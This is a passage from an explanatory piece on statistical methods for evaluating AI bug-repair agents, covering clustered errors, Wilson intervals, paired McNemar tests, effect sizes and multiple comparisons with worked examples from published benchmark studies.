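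A product is positive when both tasks passed or both failed, and negative when one passed and the other failed. Suppose an agent fixes both bugs from one repository and neither of two from another. The usual formula treats these as four independent observations and gives a standard error of √(0.25/4) = 25 points. Each repository adds two products of 0.25, so the extra term is 4 × 0.25/4² = 0.0625, and the clustered standard error is √(0.0625 + 0.0625) = 35 points. The usual formula gives the same error for two observations, which is reasonable because the second bug in each repository added no information.

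The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the usual one. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the usual one.

If SWE-bench Verified's 12 repositories contributed equal numbers of tasks, and pass/fail results within a repository had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error for a 50% score on 500 tasks would rise from 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Adding tasks from the same 12 repositories could not bring it below 3.2 points, so a more precise estimate for software in general would require more repositories.

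With only a dozen repositories, the clustered formula is unreliable because it has to estimate the variation between repositories from so few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with grouped questions and found that both the usual intervals and the clustered ones missed the true rate too often. The only method that didn't was a Bayesian model in which each group's success rate varies around an overall rate, and the analyst estimates the overall rate and the variation together. The test favoured this method because the simulated data came from the same kind of model, but the method is still a sensible choice for a benchmark with few repositories. Reporting the score for each repository also lets readers see whether one project dominates the result.

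### Scores near 100% and small sets

The usual interval also fails when an agent fixes almost everything or the set is small. If an agent fixes 20 of 20 bugs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. Claude Opus 5 solved 50 of the 51 tasks in V2's Hard split. Its usual 95% interval runs from 94.2% to 101.8%, but a score can't exceed 100%.

These problems arise because the usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The bell curve is a poor approximation for small sets and extreme scores. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions and true rates from 0 to 100%, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

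The Wilson interval is a simple replacement. It contains every true rate for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from that true rate instead of the observed score. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

(*R* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 50 of 51 tasks, this gives 89.7% to 99.7%.

A Bayesian interval is another good option. The analyst first treats all true success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, the true rate has a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 50 successes in 51 tasks, it runs from 89.7% to 99.5%. Bowyer and colleagues found that both methods performed well even with very few questions, and no worse than the usual interval with many.

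Dan and colleagues use Wilson intervals for the scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2. On the full 642 tasks, Opus 5 scored 99.4% (interval 98.4% to 99.8%) and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% (98.0% to 99.6%). The two intervals overlap almost completely. Both are probably somewhat too narrow when applied to other software, because the Wilson formula ignores clustering by repository. They also don't account for any errors in the verdicts.

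### Do the other bugs matter?

Researchers disagree about whether a score's margin of error should include task noise. Wang argues that it nearly always should, because people use a benchmark to learn about an agent's underlying ability. Suppose one agent always fixes the same 50 of 100 bugs and another always fixes the same 52. The second agent would lead by two on every rerun, but a different set of 100 bugs could easily reverse that lead. Wang therefore calls it incorrect to base confidence intervals on reruns alone, as Terminal-Bench did. The exceptions are benchmarks whose specific questions matter in themselves, such as famous open problems.

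*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) allows for more exceptions. It treats the benchmark's own problems as the proper target when reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. Repeating the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty would not make the score vary. Task noise, the variation that comes from which problems are sampled, matters when the problems represent a wider population.

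Both sides would accept the same calculations for Devstral-2's ten runs. Its 63.5% score has a margin of error of about 0.7 points as an estimate of its average on these 500 tasks, and about 3.7 points as an estimate for similar bugs in general. Clustering would probably widen the second margin. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, advises evaluators to state which one they are reporting.

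The wider margin is the relevant one for someone choosing an agent, because the agent will face bugs that are not in the benchmark. The narrower margin suits a developer who reruns a fixed set of tasks to check that an update has not broken anything. Nobody drew the tasks at random, so even the wider margin describes only how the score might change with other bugs that the same selection process could have produced. An agent's results on a company's private code can fall well outside the margin if that code is unlike the projects in the benchmark.

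### Cheaper ways to repeat a test

Dozens of full runs are too expensive for most evaluators, and several methods from 2026 try to get more information from fewer attempts. One approach is to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid for this, because checking after every result gives an evaluator many chances to be misled by luck. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stays valid however often the evaluator checks. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes Hsu and Shekhar's method for building one for a new model on a fixed set of questions. The method uses older models' results to choose which questions to ask next. If those results are a poor guide to the new model, the intervals shrink more slowly.

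*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) spreads a fixed budget of runs over the tasks and bases the interval on how often attempts at the same task disagree. In a replay of results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this gave narrower intervals than a simple uniform design in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals cover the score on the full benchmark, so they do not include task noise.

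Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, looks for a few tasks that are informative even when an agent attempts them only once. Datacurve had published four runs per task on its DeepSWE benchmark for dozens of model configurations. For each task, Conn repeatedly picked one of the four runs at random for every configuration and correlated the results with the configurations' scores on the whole benchmark. When Conn gave partial credit for the share of fail-to-pass tests that a patch passed, only 22 of the 113 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of the draws. With pass-or-fail verdicts, only 11 did.

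Conn then estimated how many of the best tasks were needed to distinguish Claude Opus 5 from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 20 points apart on the full benchmark. Running each model once on nine tasks, for a total of $113, gave a projected *p*-value of 0.047. The published runs of the two models had cost $3,064.

The saving is less impressive than it looks. Conn chose a pair with a large known difference, and the projection assumes that the new runs would match the published averages. Since the projected *p*-value is only just below 0.05, a real experiment of this size would miss the difference about half of the time. Detecting it the usual 80% of the time would take more tasks or runs.

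Conn recommends the method for testing changes to one agent during development and advises against using it to rank models. In a trial on eight tasks, thirteen evaluations of successive versions cost $27.86. The final version cost 58% less to run than the first (*p* = 0.008). It also scored 5.9 points higher (*p* = 0.33), but two runs of one unchanged agent on the same tasks had differed by 5.6 points, scoring 20.4% and 14.8%.

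## How should two agents be compared?

A paired test, which compares results bug by bug, is right when two agents tried the same bugs. If they tried different bugs, the right test is an independent one, which treats the two scores as results from separate samples. Using an independent test on shared bugs is an easy mistake, and it usually makes a real difference look more like chance.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Agents A and B each try the same 200 bugs once:

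| | B fixes the bug | B does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixes the bug | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| A does not | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

A scores 70% and B scores 62%.

### Two tests of the same result

The independent test uses only the two scores. If the agents were equally good, the best estimate of their shared success rate would be 264 fixes in 400 attempts, or 66%. The gap between two such scores has a standard error of

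√(0.66 × 0.34 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 4.74 points.

A's lead of 8 points is therefore *z* = 8 / 4.74 = 1.69 standard errors. Equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time (*p* = 0.09), so the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for pass-or-fail results. It sets aside the 156 bugs on which the agents agree and uses only the 44 discordant bugs, which one agent fixes and the other does not. Equally good agents should win about 22 of these each. A wins *b* = 30 and B wins *c* = 14, so

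χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 16² / 44 = 5.82,

which gives *p* = 0.016. The exact form of the test asks how often 44 tosses of a fair coin would split 30 to 14 or more unevenly. The answer is 2.3% of the time.

The paired standard error of A's lead is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(44 − 1.28) / 200 = 3.27 points.

The 95% confidence interval is 8 ± 6.4 points, or 1.6 to 14.4. The independent interval would be 8 ± 9.3, which includes zero.

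### Why pairing helps

Some bugs are hard for everyone. If the benchmark happens to contain many of them, both scores fall, and the gap between the scores changes much less than either score does. The formula for the variance of the gap captures this with a covariance term, which measures how far the two agents' results rise and fall together:

Var(*R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ) = (Var(*r*ᴬ) + Var(*r*ᴮ) − 2 Cov(*r*ᴬ, *r*ᴮ)) / *n*.

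In the example, the two variances are 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210 and 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. 55% of the bugs are fixed by both agents, compared with an expected 0.70 × 0.62 = 43.4% if their successes were independent. The covariance is the difference, 0.116. Subtracting it twice reduces the sum of the variances from 0.446 to 0.214, so pairing removes about half of the variance. An unpaired comparison would need about 420 bugs per agent to be as precise.

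Pairing removes only part of the noise. As Miller shows, only the difficulty that the agents share contributes to the covariance. The random variation between runs is independent for each agent, so it stays in the result.

The gain also depends on how much the agents' successes overlap, which can't be determined from their scores alone. Suppose A still fixes 140 bugs and B 124, but A fixes every bug that B does. A then wins all 16 discordant bugs, and the exact *p*-value is 0.00003. If the agents instead overlap as little as possible, A alone fixes 76 bugs and B alone fixes 60, and *p* is about 0.17. In that unusual case the covariance is negative, and the independent test overstates the evidence.

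Wang measured the overlap for many pairs of models and agents and found that on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one agent's score. In the invented example, these are 3.27 and 3.24 points. A reader who has only the published scores can therefore use one agent's standard error as a rough estimate of the paired standard error, though this can fail for an unusual pair.

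### What McNemar's test assumes

McNemar's test needs one verdict from each agent on each bug, and it assumes that the bugs are independent. Bugs from the same repository break this assumption, so the *p*-value is usually too small when a few projects dominate the benchmark. A problem that affects a whole run, such as a slow server that causes many timeouts, also breaks the assumption. For a similar reason, Jarmak warns that a small *p*-value does not fix a comparison based on a single score for each agent.

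The χ² form also relies on an approximation that is poor when there are few discordant bugs. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that switches to the exact form when there are fewer than 25. The exact calculation takes no noticeable time for any realistic benchmark, so an evaluator can always use it.

A discordant bug may not reveal a lasting difference between the agents, and McNemar's test does not assume that it does. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) ran five repair agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and repeated many of the runs. Two runs of an unchanged agent disagreed on 12 to 73 tasks, but the disagreements split almost evenly, so the number of tasks fixed never differed by more than 7. McNemar's test handles this correctly because it responds to an uneven split, not to the number of disagreements.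 A list of bugs that "only agent A fixed" is much weaker evidence, since a second run of B might have fixed many of them.

### When each agent has several runs

Suppose A and B each run five times on the 200 bugs, and each agent gets the same verdict on a given bug every time. An analyst who enters each run as a separate pair will count 150 wins for A and 70 for B. That gives χ² = 29.1 and a *p*-value below one in ten million. But the repeats added no new bugs, so they are no further evidence that A would do better on other bugs.

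One way to avoid this is to reduce the five runs to a single verdict, such as "fixed at least once", and apply McNemar's test to that. This discards information and compares the agents at their best instead of their average. Four other methods use all of the runs.

When each agent is run several times on every bug, a paired test can compare their success rates. If A fixes a bug in four of five runs and B in one of five, the difference for that bug is 0.6. The analyst averages the 200 differences, then divides their standard deviation by √200 to get the standard error. In the example, the variance of the differences with one run is 0.214. If half of that comes from random variation between runs, five runs reduce the variance to 0.107 + 0.107/5 = 0.128. The standard error falls to 2.5 points, and an 8-point lead has a *p*-value of about 0.002.

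Wang's comparison of two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified shows the benefit of pairing results by task. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. Pairing gave *z* = 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five successive saved versions before pairing gave *z* = 3.5.

A **permutation test** assumes that the agents are equally good, so it makes no difference which results are labelled A. Thousands of times, a computer randomly swaps the labels within each bug, keeping each agent's runs together, and recalculates the average difference. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With one run per bug, this is equivalent to the exact McNemar test.

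A **bootstrap** produces a confidence interval for the gap between the two agents. The computer draws 200 bugs at random from the 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It takes both agents' results on each bug it draws and recalculates the gap. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. To allow for clustering, it can draw whole repositories instead of single bugs, although this is unreliable with only a dozen repositories.

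**Mixed-effects logistic regression.** This models the chance of a fix directly:

log(odds that the agent fixes bug *i*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*A* + *u*ᵢ.

Here *A* is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B, *β*₁ measures A's advantage, and *u*ᵢ describes how easy bug *i* is. The values of *u*ᵢ are "random effects", meaning the analyst assumes they follow a bell curve and estimates its width. With repeated runs, the model also needs a random effect for each combination of bug and agent, because a bug may be easier for one agent in every run. Leaving it out brings back the error of counting repeated runs as new evidence.

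The regression is most useful for complicated designs, such as several agents with unequal numbers of runs, or a test of whether A's advantage grows with complexity. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) fits such regressions to 4,000 results on 200 problems, with random effects for each problem and each combination of problem and model, and estimates how the benefit of each orchestration method changes with difficulty. Regression takes more skill than the other ways of comparing agents, and the software sometimes fails to find a stable solution. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds on finance questions using a similar regression for numerical scores, excludes such failures from its results.

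Studies vary in how well they compare agents. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models on shared tasks using analysis of variance, which is simpler than the mixed-effects model it acknowledges would be more appropriate.

For two agents with the same number of runs on every bug, the paired test on success rates is usually enough.

### Does a project's history help an agent?

*HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent repairs more bugs if it receives information about the last change to the faulty lines. The study used the 854 Java bugs in Defects4J to compare three forms of this history with no history. Each version of the agent ran once per bug and received the location of the fault.

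With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the best version with history fixed 545 bugs and the version without history fixed 522. The version with history fixed 109 bugs that the other missed, so the other must have fixed 86 that it missed. The exact McNemar test, which pairs the results by bug, gives *p* = 0.12. A test that treated the two sets of results as independent would give about 0.25. The paired test is more sensitive here, but the difference is still not statistically significant, as Shi and colleagues report.

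Their other main comparison is less convincing. They count a bug as fixed by a "hybrid" if any of the three history versions fixed it. The hybrid fixes 684 bugs, against 522 without history (*p* < 0.001), but it has three attempts at each bug while the version without history has one. Extra attempts alone raise scores. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 went from 63.5% with one attempt to 76.2% with five. McNemar's test correctly shows that three attempts with history beat one without it, but it can't separate the effect of history from that of the extra attempts.

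Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero does not make agents repeatable. Shi and colleagues rely on that setting, and on using the same model in every version, to argue that the extra repairs come from the history and not from chance. The versions with and without history had different outcomes on 195 of the 854 bugs, or 23%. When Smytzek and colleagues ran unchanged agents repeatedly, outcomes differed between runs on up to 24% of tasks. Chance could therefore account for most of the bugs that only one version fixed. A fair control would give the version without history three attempts as well.

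The evidence for history is stronger with weaker models. The best form of history raised the total from 218 to 330 with Devstral-Small-2 and from 129 to 212 with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Both increases were statistically significant. Most of this advantage disappeared when the agents received a realistic guess at the fault's location instead of the exact lines.

### Cost, steps and more than two agents

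Cost and number of steps are numeric rather than pass-or-fail results, and a few very expensive or long attempts can dominate their averages. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test reduces the influence of such attempts. It takes the difference between the agents on each bug, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and compares the rank totals for the bugs that favor each agent.

Suppose that B's cost minus A's is 1, 2, −3, 4 and 500 cents on five bugs. When the differences are ranked by absolute size, the ranks add up to 12 for the four bugs on which B costs more and 3 for the other. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a *p*-value of 0.31, and would give the same value if the largest difference were 5 cents. This makes the test robust to outliers, but a company using B would still have to pay the extra 500 cents. A paired bootstrap of the average cost shows more directly which agent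 will be cheaper overall.

With three or more agents on the same bugs, Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test. For *k* agents, let *G*ⱼ be the number of bugs that agent *j* fixes and *L*ᵢ the number of agents that fix bug *i*. Then

*Q* = (*k* − 1) × (*k* Σ*G*ⱼ² − (Σ*G*ⱼ)²) / (*k* Σ*L*ᵢ − Σ*L*ᵢ²).

For the two invented agents, this gives 256 / 44 = 5.82, the same as McNemar's test. The Friedman test, a similar test for cost and steps, ranks the agents on each bug and compares their average ranks. Both tests show only whether any agents differ, so the analyst then has to compare the agents in pairs and correct for multiple comparisons.

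Shi and colleagues follow this procedure for cost. On 118 bugs with single-line fixes, they found a difference among the four versions (Friedman test, *p* < 0.001). Wilcoxon tests then showed that it came from two forms of history, which had a median cost of $0.008 per bug, compared with $0.005 without history. This analysis covers only bugs that all four versions fixed, so the comparison is fair but omits failed attempts, which can be expensive. The version with the most fixes had median costs of $0.008 to $0.023 on these bugs, depending on their complexity, but averaged $0.034 over all 854 bugs.

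### When an independent test is right

Comparing one agent's results on simple and complex bugs requires a test for independent samples, because no bug is in both groups. Without history, HAFixAgent with DeepSeek fixed 137 of 167 bugs that need a single-line fix (82%) and 50 of 128 bugs whose fixes span several files (39%). The usual test for such counts is the chi-square test, which for two groups is equivalent to the *z* test in the invented example. Here *z* is about 7.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

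Fisher's exact test is better than the chi-square test for small groups. If an agent fixes five of six simple bugs and one of six complex ones, the chi-square test gives *p* = 0.02 and Fisher's test gives 0.08. The Mann-Whitney test can compare cost or steps on different sets of bugs. It ranks all the results together and checks whether one group tends to have higher ranks.

Some questions need both paired and independent comparisons. To test whether history helps more with simple bugs than with complex ones, an analyst should pair the results within each group and then treat the two groups as independent. In Shi and colleagues' results, the best form of history gained 11 single-line bugs and lost 8, a net gain of 1.8 points with a standard error of 2.6. It gained 12 multi-file bugs and lost 14, a net loss of 1.6 points with a standard error of 4.0. These effects differ by 3.4 points, with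 a standard error of √(2.6² + 4.0²) = 4.8, so there is no good evidence that the effect depends on complexity.

Independent tests are also the fallback when two agents tried the same bugs but nobody published the results for each bug.

### Judging two patches for the same bug

Pairing can also help when people judge the quality of patches. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, compared their agent Kumushi with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 178 security bugs in C and C++ programs. Both used GPT-5.2. Kumushi produced plausible patches for 152 bugs and Codex for 153. Only 17 bugs had a plausible patch from just one agent, 8 from Kumushi and 9 from Codex, so the automated checks could not separate the agents.

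Three raters then judged whether each plausible patch repaired the root cause or only suppressed the crash. They judged 129 of Kumushi's 152 patches (84.9%) and 119 of Codex's 153 (77.8%) to be root-cause fixes. A test that treats the two sets of patches as independent samples gives a *p*-value of about 0.11.

Finally, the raters compared the two patches for each of the 144 bugs that both agents patched, without knowing which agent wrote which. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and called the other 37 ties. A sign test, which is the exact McNemar calculation applied to preferences, gives *p* = 0.0065 for the split of 68 to 39.

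Wang, Basque and colleagues conclude that controlling for bug difficulty confirmed the gap in root-cause fixes. However, their last comparison used a different outcome as well as a different test, because it measured which patch raters preferred. When both patches repaired the root cause, raters could still prefer the more precise one or the one with fewer unrelated edits. The result is good evidence that raters preferred Kumushi's patches. An analyst could test the gap in root-cause fixes itself by applying McNemar's test to the root-cause labels for the same 144 bugs.

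### Separating the model from the scaffold

Both agents in that study used the same model, so the model can't explain the raters' preference. Their scaffolds differed in several ways. Kumushi received a ranked list of suspicious functions and guidelines for writing good fixes, and it cost an average of $4.02 per bug, compared with $0.86 for Codex. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

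A comparison between agents that differ in both model and scaffold shows even less about the cause. Shi and colleagues ran HAFixAgent without history and an older agent, RepairAgent, with the same three models on Defects4J:

| Model | HAFixAgent without history | RepairAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 522 | 348 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 218 | 252 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 129 | 207 |

All three differences between the agents are statistically significant, but the first favors HAFixAgent and the other two favor RepairAgent, so neither scaffold is better in all three comparisons. The scaffold also affects the measured gap between models. DeepSeek leads Qwen by 393 bugs in HAFixAgent and by 141 in RepairAgent. Shi and colleagues suggest that Qwen does better in RepairAgent because Qwen is optimized for structured tool calls, which RepairAgent uses and HAFixAgent does not.

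In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used mixed-effects models of about 30,000 attempts on nine agent benchmarks to estimate the reliability of rankings. A reliability of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, means that differences in scores entirely reflect lasting differences between the agents or models being ranked. Rankings of whole agents had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84, because models that do well in one scaffold may do worse in another. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10.

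Only one of those benchmarks, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, tests bug repair. It had 24 models but only 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so just two models ran in both scaffolds. The evidence that scaffolds matter in general is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they matter in bug repair.

To compare models, an evaluator should run them in the same scaffold, and preferably repeat the comparison in several scaffolds. To compare scaffolds, the evaluator should hold the model fixed. A company choosing between two complete products can compare them as they are, as long as it doesn't credit the model alone for the result.

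Smytzek and colleagues' study is a good example of changing one thing at a time. They ran each of five agents with and without a diagnosis of how the failing tests diverged from the passing ones, keeping the model and settings the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5, mini-SWE-agent fixed 168 of 300 tasks without the diagnosis and 201 with it. It fixed 43 tasks only with the diagnosis and 10 only without it. The bootstrap interval for the improvement is 6.7 to 15.7 percentage points. All five agents improved significantly with both models tested.

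Smytzek and colleagues combined the five agents' results within each task instead of treating them as five independent pieces of evidence. They counted the tasks that more agents solved with the diagnosis than without it, and the tasks that fewer solved, then applied a sign test. Their tests and intervals still treat tasks from the same project as independent, although Django and SymPy supply 191 of the 300. A cruder check, which compares results by project, allows for this. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combined success rate rose in all 12 projects. If rises and falls were equally likely, that would happen less than once in a thousand times.

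They also tested whether any plausible diagnosis would help. When mini-SWE-agent with the model Qwen3.5 received the diagnosis of a different bug from the same project, it solved 119 tasks, compared with an average of 118 without a diagnosis and 198 with the right one, so the content of the diagnosis matters. But the diagnosis came from running the developers' hidden tests, which a team with a new bug report would not normally have. Giving the agent the output of those tests instead of the diagnosis produced 40% of the improvement.

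### Publishing the result for each bug

A paired test requires per-bug results for each agent, which a table of overall scores doesn't contain. In the invented example, scores of 70% and 62% are compatible with *p*-values from 0.00003 to 0.17.

Chandrahas reanalyzed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, but could use only independent tests because the models' answers to individual questions were not public. After correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Paired tests might well have shown some of these three gaps to be significant, since models tend to get the same questions wrong.

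Miller recommends that reports include the difference between each pair of models, its paired standard error and the correlation between their results. These figures are enough to compare the models in the report, but researchers who want to compare them with an agent tested later need the verdict on every bug. They can also use those verdicts to recalculate the scores if an audit finds that some tasks were defective.

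The file can be simple, with one row per attempt, listing the bug's identifier, repository, model, scaffold and its version, run number, verdict, cost and number of steps. Wang recommends including several runs per task where possible.

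## How large is the difference, and how many comparisons were made?

A *p*-value depends on the number of bugs as well as the size of the difference between the agents, so it does not show how large the difference is. In the 200-bug example, agent A fixes 140 bugs, B fixes 124, and the exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.023. With 2,000 bugs and the same proportions, A would still lead by 8 percentage points, but the *p*-value would be below one in a trillion.

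A large benchmark can therefore make a small difference statistically significant. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, Chandrahas found that a 1.5-point gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B was significant even after correction for 36 comparisons. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that any difference becomes significant with enough repetitions, which is true if the difference is real, however small. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) advises researchers to focus on the effect size, which measures how large the difference is, and on its confidence interval.

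### Sizing a difference in repair rates

Let *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ be the two resolved rates, *b* the number of bugs that only A fixes, and *c* the number that only B fixes. Four effect sizes are common:

| Effect size | Formula | 200-bug example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in percentage points | *R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ | 70 − 62 = 8 |
| Odds ratio | [*R*ᴬ / (1 − *R*ᴬ)] / [*R*ᴮ / (1 − *R*ᴮ)] | (140/60) / (124/76) = 1.43 |
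| Matched odds ratio | *b* / *c* | 30 / 14 = 2.14 |
| Cohen's *h* | 2 arcsin √*R*ᴬ − 2 arcsin √*R*ᴮ | 1.98 − 1.81 = 0.17 |

The difference in percentage points is the easiest measure to use because it is how many more bugs A fixes out of every hundred. The odds ratio is common for yes-or-no outcomes, and *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) credits Arcuri and Briand with recommending it. However, the odds ratio can make tiny differences look large when both agents rarely fail. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 failed 4 of 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 failed 6. The gap is 0.3 percentage points, but the odds ratio is 1.50, which is larger than A's 1.43 over B.

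Cohen's *h* also gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. An 8-point gain from 91% to 99% has an *h* of 0.41, compared with 0.17 for a gain from 62% to 70%. Cohen's *h* is mainly useful for planning, because the number of bugs needed to detect a given *h* in an independent comparison is about the same whatever the starting rate.

The two odds ratios in the table differ because the ordinary one compares overall rates, while the matched one estimates A's advantage on a single bug, assuming that the advantage is the same for every bug. Suppose that half of a benchmark's bugs are easy and half are hard, and that A has twice B's odds of fixing each bug. If B fixes 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, A fixes 94.7% and 18.2%. Overall, B fixes 50% and A 56.5%, which is an odds ratio of 1.30 rather than 2. Averaging over bugs of different difficulty pulls the ordinary odds ratio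 toward 1.

A report should therefore state which odds ratio it gives. If it gives the matched odds ratio, it should also give the difference in percentage points, because the matched ratio ignores bugs on which the agents agree. If the 30 and 14 discordant bugs came from a set of 20,000, the ratio would still be 2.14, but A's lead would be 0.08 percentage points. The matched ratio is also imprecise when there are few discordant bugs. For 30 against 14, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.0.

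The choice of effect size can change a study's conclusion. Shi and colleagues, who gave repair agents information about a project's history, report that the gain on Defects4J "grows steadily as the model weakens". They measure the gain as a percentage of the bugs that the agent fixed without history. Their counts also give the other measures:

| Model | Bugs fixed without and with history (of 854) | Relative gain | Gain in points | Odds ratio | Matched odds ratio |
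| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 522, 545 | 4.4% | 2.7 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 218, 330 | 51.4% | 13.1 | 1.84 | 2.96 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 129, 212 | 64.3% | 9.7 | 1.86 | 2.89 |

Qwen, the weakest of the three models, has the largest relative gain partly because it had the lowest baseline. Devstral gained more percentage points than Qwen, and their gains are nearly equal by either odds ratio. The data support the claim that history helped the two weaker models more than DeepSeek, but not that the benefit rises steadily as models get weaker.

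### Sizing a difference in cost or time

For costs and times, researchers often use effect sizes based on order alone. The Vargha-Delaney statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen result from one group is larger than one from the other, with ties counting half:

*Â* = P(*X* > *Y*) + ½ P(*X* = *Y*).

Cliff's delta puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

*δ* = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*) = 2*Â* − 1.

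Suppose B's attempts cost 15, 25 and 40 cents and A's cost 10, 20 and 30. In six of the nine possible pairs B's attempt costs more, so *Â* = 6/9 = 0.67 and *δ* = (6 − 3)/9 = 0.33. For larger samples, *Boosting API Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2020) gives a shortcut:

*Â* = (*S*/*m* − (*m* + 1)/2) / *n*,

where *S* is the sum of the first group's ranks when all the results are ranked together, and *m* and *n* are the sizes of the two groups. B's costs have ranks 2, 4 and 6, so *S* = 12 and *Â* is again 0.67.

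Like the Wilcoxon test, both statistics disregard how extreme the largest costs are, so a report also needs the difference in average cost. They also ignore which bug each cost belongs to. When both agents tried the same bugs, the usual rank-based measure is the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation, which uses the rank totals from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

*r* = (*W*⁺ − *W*⁻) / (*W*⁺ + *W*⁻).

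*W*⁺ is the total of the ranks for the increases, and *W*⁻ is the total for the decreases. In the five-bug cost example, the totals were 12 and 3, so *r* = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

### A "medium" effect from no change

Many papers translate effect sizes into words. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (2026) gives the usual cut-offs for Cohen's *d*, which compares averages, as 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. Researchers apply the same cut-offs to Cohen's *h*, which compares proportions, and on that scale A's 8-point lead is less than "small". For a company with 10,000 bugs a year, that lead would mean 800 more fixes.

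The labels can also suggest an effect where there is hardly any. Chen and Jiang used SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, to count bugs in the files that agents had changed. For SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SonarQube found 37 bugs before the agent's 165 successful patches and 37 after. Chen and Jiang still report an effect size of 0.3333, which they label "Medium", though they also say the change was not significant.

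The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation, and the Wilcoxon test normally drops every pair that did not change. The totals don't reveal which patches changed the count, but in the simplest pattern that fits, four patches each add one bug and a fifth removes four. The four additions share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average rank of 2.5 and together they total 10. The large removal gets rank 5. Then

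*r* = (10 − 5) / (10 + 5) = 0.33.

In this reconstruction, the "medium" effect describes only five of the 165 patches. With only five changes, the test could not have reached significance at the 0.05 level even if all five had been in the same direction, since the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

In the same table, the developers' own 500 patches reduced the count from 97 to 95, yet the effect is −1.0000, the most extreme value possible. Every patch that changed the count must have lowered it, so at most two patches changed it. AutoCodeRover's patches reduced the count from 25 to 24, and the effect is exactly zero, labelled "Negligible". A reader who saw only the labels would conclude that the developers' patches had a large effect, SWE-agent's a medium one and AutoCodeRover's none.

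A change can be statistically significant and have a "Large" effect size even when the average barely moves. Chen and Jiang report such a result for the share of duplicated lines, which averaged 0.0036 both before and after the developers' patches. Many tiny reductions would produce this result. The raw change and the number of patches that account for it are much harder to misread than a significance test and an effect-size label.

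### How false positives accumulate

A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. If an evaluator runs *N* independent tests at threshold *α* and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − *α*)^*N*.

At the usual threshold of 0.05, this is 5% for one test, 26% for six and 64% for twenty.

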